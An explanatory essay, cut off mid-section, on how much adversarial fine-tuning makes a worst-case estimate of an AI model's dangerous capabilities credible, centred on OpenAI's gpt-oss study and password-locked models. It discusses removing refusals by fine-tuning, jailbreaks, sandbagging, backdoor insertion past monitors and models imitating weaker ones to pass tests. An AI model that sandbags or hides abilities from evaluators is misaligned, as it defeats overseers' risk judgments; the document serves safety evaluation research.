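# How much fine-tuning effort makes a worst-case estimate of an AI model's capabilities credible

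## What does a worst-case capability estimate claim?

A worst-case capability estimate is a claim that no actor with a given amount of money, data, skill and computing power could get an AI model to score above some level on a dangerous task. To make the estimate, evaluators take the role of the attacker. They train the model further to be as good as possible at, for example, troubleshooting virology experiments or breaking into computer networks, and then test it. Developers treat the resulting score as a ceiling on what such an actor could achieve. This procedure is called an adversarial fine-tuning evaluation, and OpenAI calls the training step "malicious fine-tuning".

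A worst-case capability estimate is only as credible as the fine-tuning effort behind it, and nobody has settled how much effort is enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's statement of its safety plans, leaves the question open.

### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple processing units. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next, and they determine how the model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes how developers set them. Pre-training exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Post-training then refines the result and costs much less. Fine-tuning is further training of this kind, applied to a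 model that already works, and anyone with the weights and some hardware can do it.

Two forms of fine-tuning matter here. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers, called demonstrations, so somebody has to be able to write good ones. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training pushes the model towards whatever scored well, so RL requires a way to recognise success but no demonstrations.

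Developers use both methods to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, either by showing it demonstrations of refusals or by rewarding it for harmless answers over harmful ones. Neither method removes the underlying knowledge. The DeepMind paper cites evidence that this training mostly affects the first few words or word fragments of a reply, which helps explain why a little more fine-tuning undoes it. Fine-tuning a model to undo its refusals is called anti-refusal training, and it produces a "helpful-only" model.

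A capability threshold is a level of ability at which access to the model would make someone significantly more able to do severe harm than they are with the tools they already have. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, for instance, if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Most large developers have published policies built on such thresholds. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes these policies as nested if-then commitments. If a model crosses a threshold, the company must apply certain safeguards, up to not releasing the model.

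Testing a model as users will get it is a poor way to find out which side of the line it falls on. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this the key flaw of earlier safety testing, and its results for gpt-oss, which OpenAI published for anyone to download, illustrate the problem. The released version scored 0.0 on one set of free-response biology questions because it refused to answer. An attacker who downloads the weights can remove the refusals, train the model on material from the field, and connect it to a browser or a terminal. The zero gives no information about how well that modified model would do.

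Elicitation means bringing out a model's best performance, whether by prompts, tools or training. A capability score reported without describing the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) puts it.

### Why every test gives a lower bound

The difficulty with ceilings fits in one line of algebra. Let B be an effort budget: compute, data, expert labour, time and methods. Let C\*(B) be the best score that any procedure within that budget could get out of the model. Evaluators with budget B try some of those procedures, never all of them, and report their best result, C. The best of some cannot beat the best of all, so

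C ≤ C\*(B).

The difference, C\*(B) − C, is under-elicitation. The test can't measure it, because nobody observes C\*(B). The inequality applies to the model's true rate, and a score from a finite set of questions can land slightly above that rate by luck. A larger budget never lowers C\*, because anyone with a larger budget can still do everything a smaller one allows.

A success therefore shows that the model has a capability, but a failure is only weak evidence that it doesn't. The central point of *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) is that evaluations establish lower bounds on capability but cannot, within the current paradigm, establish upper bounds. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) calls this a commonplace.

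A ceiling is a claim in the other direction. It concerns an attacker with some budget A, and it states that C\*(A) lies below the threshold T. Seeing that C is below T does not get you there. The argument needs a further premise about effort, of the form

C\*(A) ≤ C + m,

where m is the most that such an attacker could add to the evaluators' result. Given that premise, the model is safely under the line whenever C + m < T.

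In a hypothetical example, a developer decides that a model becomes dangerous once it can solve 70% of a set of laboratory troubleshooting tasks. The released version scores 5% because it declines most of them. After anti-refusal training it scores 44%, and after weeks of training on the subject it scores 58%, which is 12 points below the threshold. If the developer has good grounds to think that no attacker within the budget could add more than 8 points, the worst case is 66%, which is still below the threshold. If an attacker might add 15 points, the worst case is 73%, which is above it. With the same test score and threshold, the conclusion depends entirely on m, the most points an attacker could add, which the test does not measure.

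Twelve points may be too small a margin. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the test's buffer overflows, a classic type of memory bug. Then a project called Naptime built better software around the same model, without retraining it, and the model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when it had several. The jump is partly due to how weak the first attempt was, and a team that fine-tunes seriously would probably leave a smaller gap, but that is only a judgment about how large m needs to be.

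One way to arrive at a value for m is to argue that the evaluators are better than the attackers, so that C is already at least C\*(A) and m is zero. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle for misuse, because evaluators may have versions of the model without safety training, and fine-tuning access that outsiders lack. Publishing the weights removes most of that advantage, since everyone then has the same model and the two sides differ only in skill, data and money.

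The DeepMind paper considers a conservative rule under which evaluators put in more effort, weighted for quality, than an attacker likely would. It calls this rule probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. The concern about wasted effort is legitimate, but the concession is strange because meeting this rule is the only condition that would make m zero.

Another approach is to allow a margin for the possibility that evaluators fail to elicit a model's full capability. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which lays out how a developer might argue that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks, makes adequate elicitation an explicit part of the argument. It notes that better demonstrations could have produced a better score and suggests setting the threshold conservatively to compensate. The margin needed depends on how much capability evaluators tend to miss, which researchers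 can study on models whose hidden ability they already know.

The terms used in this area can hide an assumption about attackers. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) rightly ask developers to assess what a well-resourced actor could extract by fine-tuning, rather than the model as released. But they describe simulated attacks as giving "tighter upper bounds", when a simulated attack actually raises the lower bound on what an attacker could extract. It gives an upper bound only for attackers who would do no better than the simulation, and that assumption needs a separate argument.

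The premise also means nothing until someone specifies the attacker. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Tse and colleagues sort actors into four tiers, from ordinary users who don't modify the weights to groups with resources comparable to a developer's. They also note that a strong team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The relevant budget when choosing A for an open-weight model is therefore that of the most capable actor willing to share the modified model.

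Sometimes evaluators cannot support any value of m that keeps the model below the threshold. For example, Zhang reports that in February 2026, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic also warned that the next threshold might soon become impossible to rule out.

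### Bounding the attacker and bounding the model

The threat discussed so far has been a person. In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025), Josh Clymer separates that case from one in which the threat is the model itself. He first divides a capability evaluation into four steps, and one of his examples is a test of whether a model would plant backdoors in its developer's code.

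1. Specify a risk metric: the number of backdoors the model inserts over a period of use.
2. Construct a proxy task: programming problems on which the model tries to insert backdoors while monitors look for them.
3. Elicit capabilities: a red team, meaning people who play the adversary, prompts the model to carry out the most promising attacks.
4. Extrapolate: estimate from those results how many backdoors the model might insert in real use.

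Fine-tuning belongs to the third step. Even a perfect ceiling from that step applies only to the proxy task, and the first, second and fourth steps add their own errors. The m in the algebra above does not account for any of these limitations. The DeepMind paper gives the clearest example. Evaluators cannot check whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, so they check something like whether the model helps that person pass a multiple-choice test.

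In the third step, Clymer distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could get out of the model by prompting it, building tools around it or retraining it. The red team stands in for the adversary, so the argument rests on comparing the red team's labour and skills with the adversary's. His example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and are individually more skilled.

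The comparison is easy only while conditions stay fixed. Training methods improve, and Clymer doubts that a developer could ever assemble a team that represents the whole machine-learning research community. He proposes repeating the evaluation as methods advance, which makes sense for a model on the developer's own servers. Once the weights are published, the developer can still repeat the evaluation but can no longer withdraw the model if the result is bad.

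Generalization-bounding elicitation concerns what the model might do of its own accord in deployment that it did not do in the test. The model may be sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). It may retain an aversion to harmful tasks that survived the anti-refusal training. Or it may imitate what a human would write when a less human strategy would work better. The size of the red team does very little to rule these out. The developer has to argue that any such habit would also appear during training, that training penalises it, and that penalising it removes it.

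Estimates for misuse and for misalignment are easy to confuse because they use almost the same techniques, but failing to elicit an ability matters differently for each. If evaluators' best fine-tuning doesn't reveal an ability, an attacker with the same methods would probably miss it too, so the failure has limited consequences for misuse. Barnett and Thiergart similarly argue that only abilities humans can elicit matter for misuse. But a misaligned model acting on its own could use abilities that nobody had managed to elicit.

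Mahran's formal version of the lower-bound argument bears on this second purpose. He represents both a model and its evaluator by the distinctions each can draw between inputs. A model that draws finer distinctions than its evaluator can always ignore some of them and answer like a cruder model, but a cruder model cannot fake distinctions it does not draw. Testing can therefore establish a minimum level of ability but never a maximum, and no behavioural test could detect a model that exactly imitated a weaker one. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume the model is cooperating.

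The theorem is a weaker objection to fine-tuning than it may sound. It assumes that the model can work out whatever disguise it needs, and it treats a fine-tuned model as a different agent from the original because the weights have changed. It doesn't establish whether a disguise survives the training, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Two decisions that rest on the estimate

The first decision is whether to publish a model's weights, which cannot be undone. OpenAI's results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast that release with an update of GPT-4o. When the update turned out in April 2025 to flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than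 3 million times a month.

Irreversibility also changes what the budget means, because the attacker chooses it after the release, as *A Few Steps Further* (2026) points out. The evaluators are therefore bounding an effort that nobody has yet made and that may use methods nobody has yet published. Some company policies do tie the evaluators' budget to the attacker's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one under which evaluators should extrapolate their resources to those of the relevant threat actors. Practice lags well behind these policies. Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes rigorously estimating worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering as an unsolved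 problem.

The second decision is whether to train a more capable model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers submit risk assessments before large training runs, and that regulators might eventually have to approve the runs in advance. The new model does not exist yet, so the evidence has to come from its predecessor. Developers therefore use a safety buffer. They proceed if they find signs that the current model is still some distance from the threshold, measured in training compute or in months.

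In the invented example, the successor's improvement is another unknown. The current model scores 58%, its successor might score 10 points higher before anyone fine-tunes it, and an attacker might add 8 more. The total is 76%, which is over the line, although the current model passed. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can reliably forecast the successor's gain, since the warning signs may appear only when the dangerous ability does. They also note that a misaligned model could do harm during its own training or internal use, before any test of the finished product. An approval decision therefore needs a limit on what the model might do unprompted as well as on what attackers could make it do.

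## What did OpenAI's test of gpt-oss spend, and what did it find?

In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published an account of how they had tried to make gpt-oss dangerous before the company released it. Further training raised the model's biology scores a good deal but barely raised its hacking scores. On most tests the retrained model stayed below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to fall short of its High threshold. Wallace and colleagues describe an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but they do not report how much computing OpenAI's own training runs used.

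### The attacker and the budget

Wallace and colleagues assume the attacker is an organisation with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect training data in the dangerous field, and roughly seven figures in US dollars to spend on computing. It lacks only the expertise and computing power to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, so it has to start from the published weights.

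OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the original training of the larger model at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, that is $4.2 million. The attacker's seven-figure budget would buy between half a million and five million hours, so it might cover the chip time for the whole original run. Failed experiments, data and salaries would add to the bill, which is presumably why building from scratch stays out of reach. How much chip time OpenAI's fine-tuning used is not public, so in the algebra of the previous section, we can roughly estimate the attacker's budget A but not the evaluators' budget B.

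OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss with the same reinforcement learning system that the company uses for its own reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Few attackers could have had a system as good in August 2025. An attacker with weaker methods gets less out of each dollar, so OpenAI may have matched the results of an attacker with a seven-figure budget while spending much less. That is a guess, because the researchers didn't measure how far skill can substitute for money.

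OpenAI trained only the larger of the two gpt-oss models, using a near-final version rather than the released one. The model card gives results for the release version, so its scores differ slightly from those in the test. The difference matters in one case, described below in the comparison with o3.

### Three training efforts

The simplest effort was anti-refusal training, an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. With only mild adjustment of the training settings, refusals fell to nearly 0% while the model kept its score on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. This result is unsurprising, since earlier work had removed refusals from other open-weight models by supervised fine-tuning. It matters mainly because the biology training built on it.

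For biology, the researchers trained the model to alternate between reasoning and searching the web, because earlier OpenAI work had found that browsing substantially improves scores on biological risk tests. The training data included public and internal biology questions, browsing tasks from another OpenAI product, and synthetic exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. They added the exercises because early experiments showed that the model lagged furthest behind human experts at this task. Wallace and colleagues note that some of these datasets take more expertise to assemble than a novice is likely to have. This makes the test stricter, because the High threshold in biology is about help to novices.

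For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, contest puzzles in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. These came from high-school, collegiate and uncategorised contests, and the researchers kept professional-level challenges for the final test. They used a separate public benchmark to decide when to stop training. The model had a command line with standard security tools and a web browser. The researchers blocked sites that contained solutions and saw no cases of cheating through the browser.

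### Biology scores rose, mostly for two reasons

The main biology results come from four tests. The table sets each against human experts and against o3 with its refusals removed.

| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response (long answers about creating a biological threat) | about 20% | above | below |
| Tacit Knowledge (multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how) | 80% for the experts' most common answer | below | one point above |
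| ProtocolQA (mistakes in published procedures) | 54% | below | below |
| TroubleshootingBench (mistakes in unpublished procedures) | 36.4% | below | below |

The largest change was on Gryphon Free Response. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after training it scored above the expert baseline. OpenAI attributes most of the biology gains to removing refusals and to the browsing tool. The specialised biology data, the part of the exercise most like a determined attacker's work, apparently added less.

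There are two ways to read that. The model may have had little more to give, in which case the ceiling is a good one. Or the specialised data may have been too thin to bring out more, in which case it isn't. The scores are the same in both cases. Protocol debugging is the best place to look, since the researchers aimed data at it specifically, and there the model still fell short of experts. OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs and laboratory experience answer the ProtocolQA questions. Their median score was 42%, and every model in the comparison, o3 included, came in below it. (The 54% in the table is the consensus of experts according to the model card and the 80th-percentile expert according to the paper.)

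TroubleshootingBench was new, and OpenAI designed it so that browsing would help as little as possible. Scientists wrote out 52 procedures that they had used in their own laboratories and that nobody could find online, then introduced errors. To do well, a model has to know something about laboratory work that it can't look up. The test's weakness is its human baseline, the 80th percentile of scores from only twelve experts. That is roughly the third-best score, and it could easily have differed by several points with another twelve experts.

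SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and about three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 (a leading Chinese open-weight model) with browsing. SecureBio's wider assessment also included design tasks and manual probing. Based on that assessment, SecureBio rated the fine-tuned model below o3 in overall reliability and depth, according to OpenAI.

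OpenAI also tried using more computing power when the model answered questions. It had several copies of the model answer the tacit-knowledge questions independently, then took the most common answer. This did not improve the score.

### Hacking scores barely moved

On professional capture-the-flag challenges, the fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the error bars. OpenAI puts the fine-tuned model three percentage points below o3. The score is fairly generous because it counts a challenge as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeds.

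The harder test used five cyber ranges, which are emulated networks where an attacker has to chain several steps together. OpenAI rated four of them easy and one medium. Without hints, every model scored zero on all five. Wallace and colleagues report some successes with hints, but OpenAI states in the model card that no model solved any scenario even with them.

OpenAI has a sensible explanation for the flat result. The original gpt-oss never refused on these hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing didn't help either, since the trained model made no attempt to browse in 74% of runs and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general mistakes in long tasks, such as misjudging how long commands could run, garbling tool calls, or dropping a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks of this kind, so training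 on a few hundred hacking puzzles was unlikely to fix these mistakes.

Every model failed the test completely, which is good evidence that all of them were far from running such an attack alone in 2025. But the scores show little about the effect of fine-tuning, because a model that fine-tuning had taken from the second step of an attack to the sixth would still have scored zero.

To check that reinforcement learning was not simply the wrong tool, the researchers tried other methods on the hacking tasks:

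- They ran supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, and a second version in which gpt-oss first put those solutions into its own words.
- They had the model propose several next steps at each point and pick the best one.
- They allowed more attempts per challenge, and estimated by extrapolation that 75% on the professional set would take 367 attempts.

OpenAI reports that none of these methods gained more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss up to o3. This is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI describes its work on supervised fine-tuning and on extra software around the model as brief, and that work covered only hacking. The result is stronger evidence against an easy gain from these methods than against a large gain from sustained work on them.

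### What the comparison with o3 can support

OpenAI assessed fine-tuned gpt-oss by comparing it with o3, and didn't try to show that it was harmless. The company had judged o3 to be below High in biology and cybersecurity. Fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3 overall, so it was probably below High too. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what a skilled user might get from o3 by tricking it. For cybersecurity, they used the ordinary version, since it refused only 0.7% of the time.

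The argument is sound if the judgment about o3 was correct and o3 was far enough below the threshold. The gap was large in hacking, where Wallace and colleagues describe the most capable released models of the time as well below the High threshold.

The margin below OpenAI's High threshold was much smaller in biology. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and that reviewed the test, describes o3 as close to that threshold. o3 had exceeded the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests in use, all but ProtocolQA. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High in biology. The fine-tuned gpt-oss model was roughly level with o3 on SecureBio's tests, so an attacker would not need to improve much on OpenAI's result to overturn the conclusion that the model was below High.

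In the paper, fine-tuned gpt-oss beats o3 by one point on the tacit knowledge test, but in the model card o3 is still the best model there, and Zhang puts its lead at 1.2 points. A two-point difference between versions of the same experiment isn't worrying in itself, but this one reversed the order of the two models, so "below o3" was never a firm result on that test.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with the best open-weight models then available: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, releasing another adds little harm. On most of the biology tests, at least one of those models came close to the released gpt-oss or beat it. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest, but the researchers did not fine-tune the other models, and they acknowledge that this underestimates the worst case for those models. The comparison therefore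 tends to overstate the risk gpt-oss adds, which makes the finding that this risk is small more believable.

Even if each open-weight release adds little risk, the total can still be large. OpenAI's researchers warn that a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could take the field past the High threshold without any single release seeming like a large advance. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that the approach relies on a target that keeps changing and on internal frameworks.

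The original 2025 abstract linked the results to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Wallace and colleagues write instead that the results led them to believe the net new harm from the release is limited. This claim depends on how gpt-oss compares with other models, so it would still hold if somebody later pushed gpt-oss well above OpenAI's scores, provided the same effort worked on its rivals.

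### Where the effort may have fallen short

OpenAI gives three reasons why it might have missed the model's maximum capabilities. Its training sets were small and incomplete, with plenty of cryptography puzzles but no real, previously unknown software vulnerabilities. The software it built around the model was basic, although other researchers had improved hacking results by letting a model delegate parts of a task to helper models. OpenAI also did no additional pre-training, for example on the biological documents it had filtered out of the original data.

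OpenAI is unusually frank about these limitations, and the first two are more serious than their place in a limitations section suggests. The assumed attacker has millions of dollars and can collect data in the relevant field, so it would have no reason to stop at 264 contest puzzles and a plain terminal. On these two points, OpenAI seems to have tried less than the attacker it set out to imitate, and better reinforcement learning may or may not make up for that.

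The paper also lists limitations of its measurements. Most of the tests use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task. The error bars on some tests, particularly those for hacking, span several percentage points, so the authors often cannot tell which of two models is better. They also left out qualities the scores do not capture, such as how easy a model is to run or how often it makes things up.

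OpenAI is inconsistent about whether its results are upper or lower bounds. In the model card, it describes the biology results as coming from "maximum elicitation conditions" designed to test the upper bound of the model's abilities. A few pages later, it cautions that the hacking results are probably lower bounds. The biology results are probably lower bounds too.

### METR's review

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI showed its plans to three outside reviewers: METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They read a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, studied a trial of the same method on o4-mini, a smaller closed model, and had an hour to question the researchers. To its credit, OpenAI got their advice before running the gpt-oss experiments, so the advice could change the experiments as well as the paper.

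METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Seven concerned elicitation and six concerned additional tests. Several focused on ProtocolQA because it was the only biology test on which o3 had scored below the experts, so it was the most likely to determine whether a model counted as High.

On the reviewers' advice, OpenAI corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, retested all the models, and added the exercises in finding protocol errors to the training data. It also credits the reviewers with prompting a new troubleshooting test, an updated virology test and a check of the training settings.

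METR gives two counts of how many of its 17 recommendations OpenAI adopted. It writes that OpenAI's model card shows nine, but its own table lists eight: five on elicitation, two on additional tests and one request for information. The model card doesn't break the figures down by reviewer. It reports that OpenAI received 22 recommendations in total and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had labelled urgent. METR may have read that nine as a count of its own recommendations. The difference matters little, and the number of adopted recommendations is a poor measure of effort anyway, because clarifying a paragraph and adding a training set each count as one.

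A reviewer urged OpenAI to generate several answers and select the best on all the tests. OpenAI had tried this in part but declined to do it on every test because it expected limited gains. It may well have been right, but a worst-case test should measure such gains rather than rely on expectations, since they directly affect the estimate of the model's maximum capabilities.

METR acknowledges that it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI had the right to review and approve its statement. METR reports that it changed no conclusions but removed, at OpenAI's request, a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one. OpenAI's guidelines also limited the advice to work that the company could do in 14 business days with data it could obtain. The corrected tests show that a good deal can be done in that time. It is probably too short for building a large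 new dataset with specialists or for months of further training, and people who download the weights have no such deadline.

METR's main remaining complaint is about the threshold. It had asked for clear criteria for calling a model High, including which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI first answered that it makes a holistic judgment. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. The model card names one indicative level, the 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, but gives no rule for combining the tests. An outsider trying to work out the safety margin therefore has OpenAI's scores, but not the threshold they had to stay below or the amount of effort that produced them.

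METR says in a footnote to its statement that OpenAI did not ask it to consider actors with more resources than the assumed attacker. METR's example is a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. OpenAI's definition excluded that case.

This case is plausible because such a company would have laboratory data, specialist staff and a legitimate reason to make the model better at biology. It would not need to intend any harm, since dangerous skill can be a by-product of training for ordinary science, as Wallace and colleagues point out. Once the start-up had published its version, an attacker could build on it with a fraction of the seven-figure budget, and OpenAI's worst-case estimate does not cover that possibility.

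### What has changed since, and who has run similar tests

By late 2026, o3 was no longer at the frontier. OpenAI rated a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). The same month, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI was delaying another model, Astra, because it had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

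In 2025 the best closed models were below the High threshold, so a developer could show that an open-weight model hacked less well than those models and conclude that it was below High too. This reasoning no longer works in 2026, because a model can be far behind the best closed models and still be above the threshold. A developer who repeated OpenAI's test now would need either an old reference model or a threshold stated in absolute terms.

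Open-weight models have also improved. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, on a simulated attack on a corporate network that takes 32 steps to complete. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack once, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The scores are not comparable with OpenAI's because the network was not one of the five OpenAI used. But the August 2025 finding that no model could finish any such exercise unaided is out of date. The figures are for Kimi K3 without retraining for hacking, so they give only a lower bound on what a retrained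 version could do.

Much of the recent testing of open-weight models corresponds to OpenAI's anti-refusal stage. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a study in which researchers easily and cheaply removed the safeguards from several open-weight models with abilities close to those of frontier models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Anthropic removed most of the refusals from GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, and also found that it wrote browser exploits nearly as well as Anthropic's own Mythos. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, show that an attacker can bypass the refusals of a still newer Moonshot model without any retraining. These tests establish that an attacker can use the skills a model already has. They don't show how much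 a well-funded attacker could add, which was the part of OpenAI's question that was expensive to answer.

Developers vary widely in what they disclose. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations, and Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the documentation for DeepSeek's v3.2. Meta said it had assessed its small open-weight model Muse Glimmer under its own framework for such releases, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026), but outsiders can't tell from such a statement whether anyone tried to make the model more dangerous.

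Moonshot has published more informative results for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed hacking material from the training data and compared the result with a similar model that had kept it. The filtered model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, and the other scored 90.5%. The comparison measures how much ability the filtering removed, but not how much an attacker could restore.

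Besides fine-tuning a model, a downloader can change it in other ways, such as editing the weights directly or merging it with another model. OpenAI's test covered none of these other changes, which Tse and colleagues would include in worst-case testing.

For closed models, outside testers sometimes get a version without safeguards, which gives them the equivalent of anti-refusal training without the work. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that SecureBio had such a version of OpenAI's latest flagship and delivered its final report less than three weeks after first receiving access. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson, 2025), by researchers from universities, non-profits and Scale AI, is closer to OpenAI's method. It describes deliberately fine-tuning Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA rather than language,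 to recover abilities that its developers had tried to keep out.

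## How many demonstrations bring out a hidden capability?

OpenAI could not tell how much ability its fine-tuned gpt-oss had not yet shown, because nobody knew what the model could do at its best. Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately hiding an ability in a model and measuring how much of it fine-tuning recovers. In these experiments, a single correct demonstration has often recovered most of the hidden ability, provided it came from the same task as the test. Multiple-choice questions have sometimes required hundreds of demonstrations. If the demonstrations are poor, the score can stay below the model's true level however many the evaluators use.

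### Models with a known answer

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained capable models to behave in two ways. When a prompt contains a password, the model answers as well as it can. Without the password, it imitates the answers of a much weaker model. Anyone who lacks the password sees a mediocre model, but the researchers can use it to measure what the model is really able to do. They then fine-tune the model without using the password and see how close they get. The result is a recovery rate:

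recovery = (score after fine-tuning − locked score) / (password score − locked score)

In a hypothetical example, a locked model solves 10% of a set of problems without the password and 50% with it. If it solves 46% after fine-tuning, the training has closed 36 points of the 40-point gap, so recovery is 90%.

Greenblatt and colleagues say a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out, and they call the capability hidden when the evaluators don't know that prompt. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary, because the dictionary would supply the ability. This definition leaves out anything that further training might add, so the password score covers less than a worst-case estimate does. It is a lower bound on what an attacker could get out of the model, although a much better one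 than the locked score.

The main experiments covered four tasks: writing code, solving competition mathematics, explaining what is wrong with a faulty program, and answering MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The locked models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. The demonstrations for code and mathematics came from GPT-4, a much stronger model, and those for the other two tasks were reference answers. A supervised fine-tuning run on the long-answer tasks took about an hour on a single H100 chip.

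### One demonstration, or several hundred

On the three tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice answer carries less information than a full written solution and is easier to memorise. A model learns much more about what a serious attempt looks like from one worked solution than from a single letter.

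The phrase "one demonstration" understates the work involved. The researchers trained on that one example at least 256 times and chose when to stop by looking at test scores. An evaluator who wants to copy the result therefore needs a good worked answer and enough scored questions to show when the training has worked. In a dangerous field, the scored questions may well take more effort to produce than the demonstration.

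Training on one subject often unlocked others. After demonstrations from a single branch of mathematics, the locked models recovered fully in the other branches. When the researchers locked one model on both code and mathematics, demonstrations from either task raised scores on both. Results across MMLU subjects were less consistent, but training still carried over from one subject to another, even when each had its own password. Those separate locks, however, hid the capability less completely even before training. One explanation the researchers offer is that "give the true answer" is a more natural rule for a model to learn than "give the true answer in biology".

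A lock added by fine-tuning a finished model may be superficial enough that a little more fine-tuning removes it. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models from scratch on a toy task of applying sequences of simple functions to four digits. Some models had the lock from the start of training, and others acquired it afterwards. Unlocking the models that had it from the start took two to four times as much data. The totals were still small, and the researchers take this as support for their main results. That seems fair for the long-answer tasks, where one demonstration would become at most four. On a task like MMLU, the same factor would turn a few hundred demonstrations into something like a thousand, which would take a lot of expert time, but nobody has shown that the factor carries over from toy models to real ones.

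Fine-tuning on a small number of demonstrations also gives unreliable results, which averages tend to hide. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler form of hidden capability, in which the prompt tells the model to answer wrongly. The researchers fine-tuned on four, eight or sixteen correct answers and repeated each run five times. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of their results for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and hacking, and ARC-Challenge covers school science.

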